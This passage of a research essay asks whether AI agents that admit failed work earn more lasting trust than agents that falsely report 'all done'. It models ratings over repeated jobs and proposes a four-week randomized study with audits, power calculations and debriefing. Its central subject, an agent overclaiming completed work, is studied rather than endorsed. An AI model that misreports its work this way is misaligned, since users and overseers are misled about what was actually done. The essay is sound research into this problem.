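Yet the average score for "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose slightly, from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 out of five. So the result depends on how researchers ask about trust as well as when. The class was also largely a demonstration, whereas the project required working code, so the kind of use may have mattered as much as the length. And students couldn't just stop using Copilot, because the project was coursework that called for it.

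One overall trust score can also hide changes that differ by context. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to judge AI's reliability, data safety and ethical use separately, rather than settling at one level of trust.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people's reactions to a chatbot for four weeks, the minimum that earlier research suggests for studying nonlinear change. All 110 people who began the study already used AI companions, so it provides little evidence about people who try such products and stop using them.

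The dissertation *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* combines the experiments on legal advice, a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some early experiences anchored people's behavior, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which may not always be appropriate, according to the dissertation. The interviews cover the longest period, but people who still use a tool don't represent those who abandoned it.

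None of these longer studies randomly assigned people to true and false reports of finished work. The best-known account of long-term trust in robots is a theory and doesn't provide that evidence. According to Kalluri's (2026) summary in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, de Visser and colleagues (2020) proposed that people and robots build up "relationship equity", accumulated goodwill that helps predict whether trust will become calibrated over time. Candid reports might increase that goodwill and discovered overclaims might reduce it, but studies would need to measure this.

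Kalluri's own study is a computer simulation. Trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, which completed only 33.4% of its tasks. No people took part, so the result shows only what follows from the rules he programmed.

### How duration can reverse a result

A single session can measure users' disappointment when an AI admits failure, but it may end before anyone discovers an overclaim. In an earlier invented example, users rated a report of "all done" at 5 when they believed it, and an admitted failure at 3. Suppose two agents each fail at part of every job, and one admits it while the other says "all done." Users have a 25% chance of discovering each overclaim before the next job, and after the first discovery they rate every later report from that agent at 2.

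| Job | Chance that the user has discovered nothing yet | Average rating, overclaiming agent | Rating, candid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 42% | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 32% | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 13% | 2.40 | 3.00 |

Researchers who stopped after four jobs would conclude that users prefer the overclaiming agent, while those who looked only at the eighth job would conclude the opposite. The average over all eight jobs would still favor the overclaiming agent, at 3.35.

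The reversal also depends on how often users discover overclaims. If they had a 5% chance of discovering one on each job, they wouldn't trust the candid agent more until the 23rd job. A study could therefore run for two months and find no benefit from candor just because few people had opened the files.

Time can also work against candor. Users may tire of bad news, or a candid agent may lose them in the first week.

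### A study that could test the claim

Researchers could test whether candor lowers satisfaction at first and improves reliance later by paying people to prepare ten files for a client twice a week for four weeks. Participants could give any file to an agent or prepare it by hand. A practice batch would let some of the novelty wear off first.

The agent would do equally good work for everyone, because the researchers would prepare its output in advance and the same two files in each batch would fail. Only the reports and the audits would differ between three randomly assigned groups:

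- The candid group reads "eight done, two failed", with the names of the two files. After the fourth batch, an audit confirms the agent's reports.
- The second group reads "all done". After the fourth batch, the same audit shows that the reports were false.
- The third group also reads "all done", but gets no audit until the study ends.

The reports would cover only the files that a participant had delegated. Comparing the first two groups would show how admitting failure and overclaiming success affect trust once users know the truth, and comparing the last two would show the effect of discovery itself. Some people would find the unfinished files before the audit, so the researchers would have to record which files each person opened and when.

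Participants would earn the same for a finished batch whether or not they used the agent, so they could stop using it without losing money. The researchers would keep surveying people who stopped delegating. If someone left the study, the researchers would pay them to answer a few last questions. This would separate quitting the agent from quitting the study. The gig drivers' reliance score combined the two.

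The researchers would need to measure satisfaction twice per batch, right after the report and again a few days later. To measure checking, they would record how many files people opened, how long checking took and how many unfinished files people caught. To measure delegation, they would count how many of the next ten files people handed over. They could also measure whether trust was warranted. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of language-model agents as daily assistants, asked people about their trust at each stage of a task and scored each answer as calibrated or miscalibrated. Here, trusting a finished file or doubting an unfinished one would count as calibrated.

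Trust ratings can't replace records of what people actually delegate. Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, had people build block structures with a robot or human partner that made a mistake and then apologized. After the apology, trust in the robot returned to its starting level. But the gap between people's willingness to rely on the robot and on the human narrowed after the mistake and then widened again after the apology.

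The results would support the claim if the candid group was less satisfied during the first four batches but then caught more unfinished files with less checking. They would count against it if the second group soon went back to accepting every "all done" and its work didn't suffer, or if many people in the candid group stopped using the agent in the first two weeks and did worse without it.

### How many participants it would need

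Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. With one measurement per person, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Measuring each person eight times makes their average more precise, though less so than eight separate people would, because one person's answers resemble each other. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.5, the required number shrinks by a factor of

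(1 + 7 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.5625

That leaves about 99 people per group. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to recruit 99 / 0.7, or 142.

However, this calculation is for a difference in the average over all eight batches, which could hide the reversal the study is meant to detect. If candor lowered satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations in the first four batches and raised it by 0.3 in the last four, the overall difference would be zero. The researchers should analyze the two halves separately. With four measurements in each half, the factor is (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.625, so they need about 110 people per group, or 158 before dropout, for a total of 474 across three groups.

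Recruiting extra people restores the precision lost to dropout but doesn't remove the bias. If the angriest 30% of the second group leave, a larger study will just give a more precise estimate for the people who stayed.

### Deceiving participants for several weeks

Two of the three groups would read false reports for up to four weeks, which is a more serious deception than a false answer in a half-hour survey. The researchers should supply the files, so that nobody loses their own work, and should pay participants for any time they spend repairing files. Nobody should lose money for believing a false report.

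Warning participants about false reports in the consent form would prompt them to check everything. The researchers could instead state on the form that they will withhold some details about the software until the end, and that anyone uncomfortable with this should decline. Everyone would read the same form, so the comparison between groups would stay fair, although participants in every group might check more than ordinary users do.

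After four weeks of false reports, the researchers should tell participants exactly which reports were false and that the research team wrote them. Otherwise the second group might go on to distrust other agents that don't deserve it, and the third might keep believing every report that says "all done".

People who drop out should promptly receive the same debriefing, since they may be the ones the deception upset most. They could then warn people still taking part, so researchers should avoid recruiting participants who are friends or colleagues. Everyone should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing. Researchers should publish the number of withdrawals for each group, because more withdrawals from the groups that read false reports would be another form of selective dropout.

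A study could avoid inventing false reports by using a real agent that sometimes overclaims. One group would see the agent's reports unaltered, and another would see them with corrections from software that checks each claim against the agent's record. The researchers would have less control over when failures occurred, and they would still need to give the first group a list of the false claims they had found.
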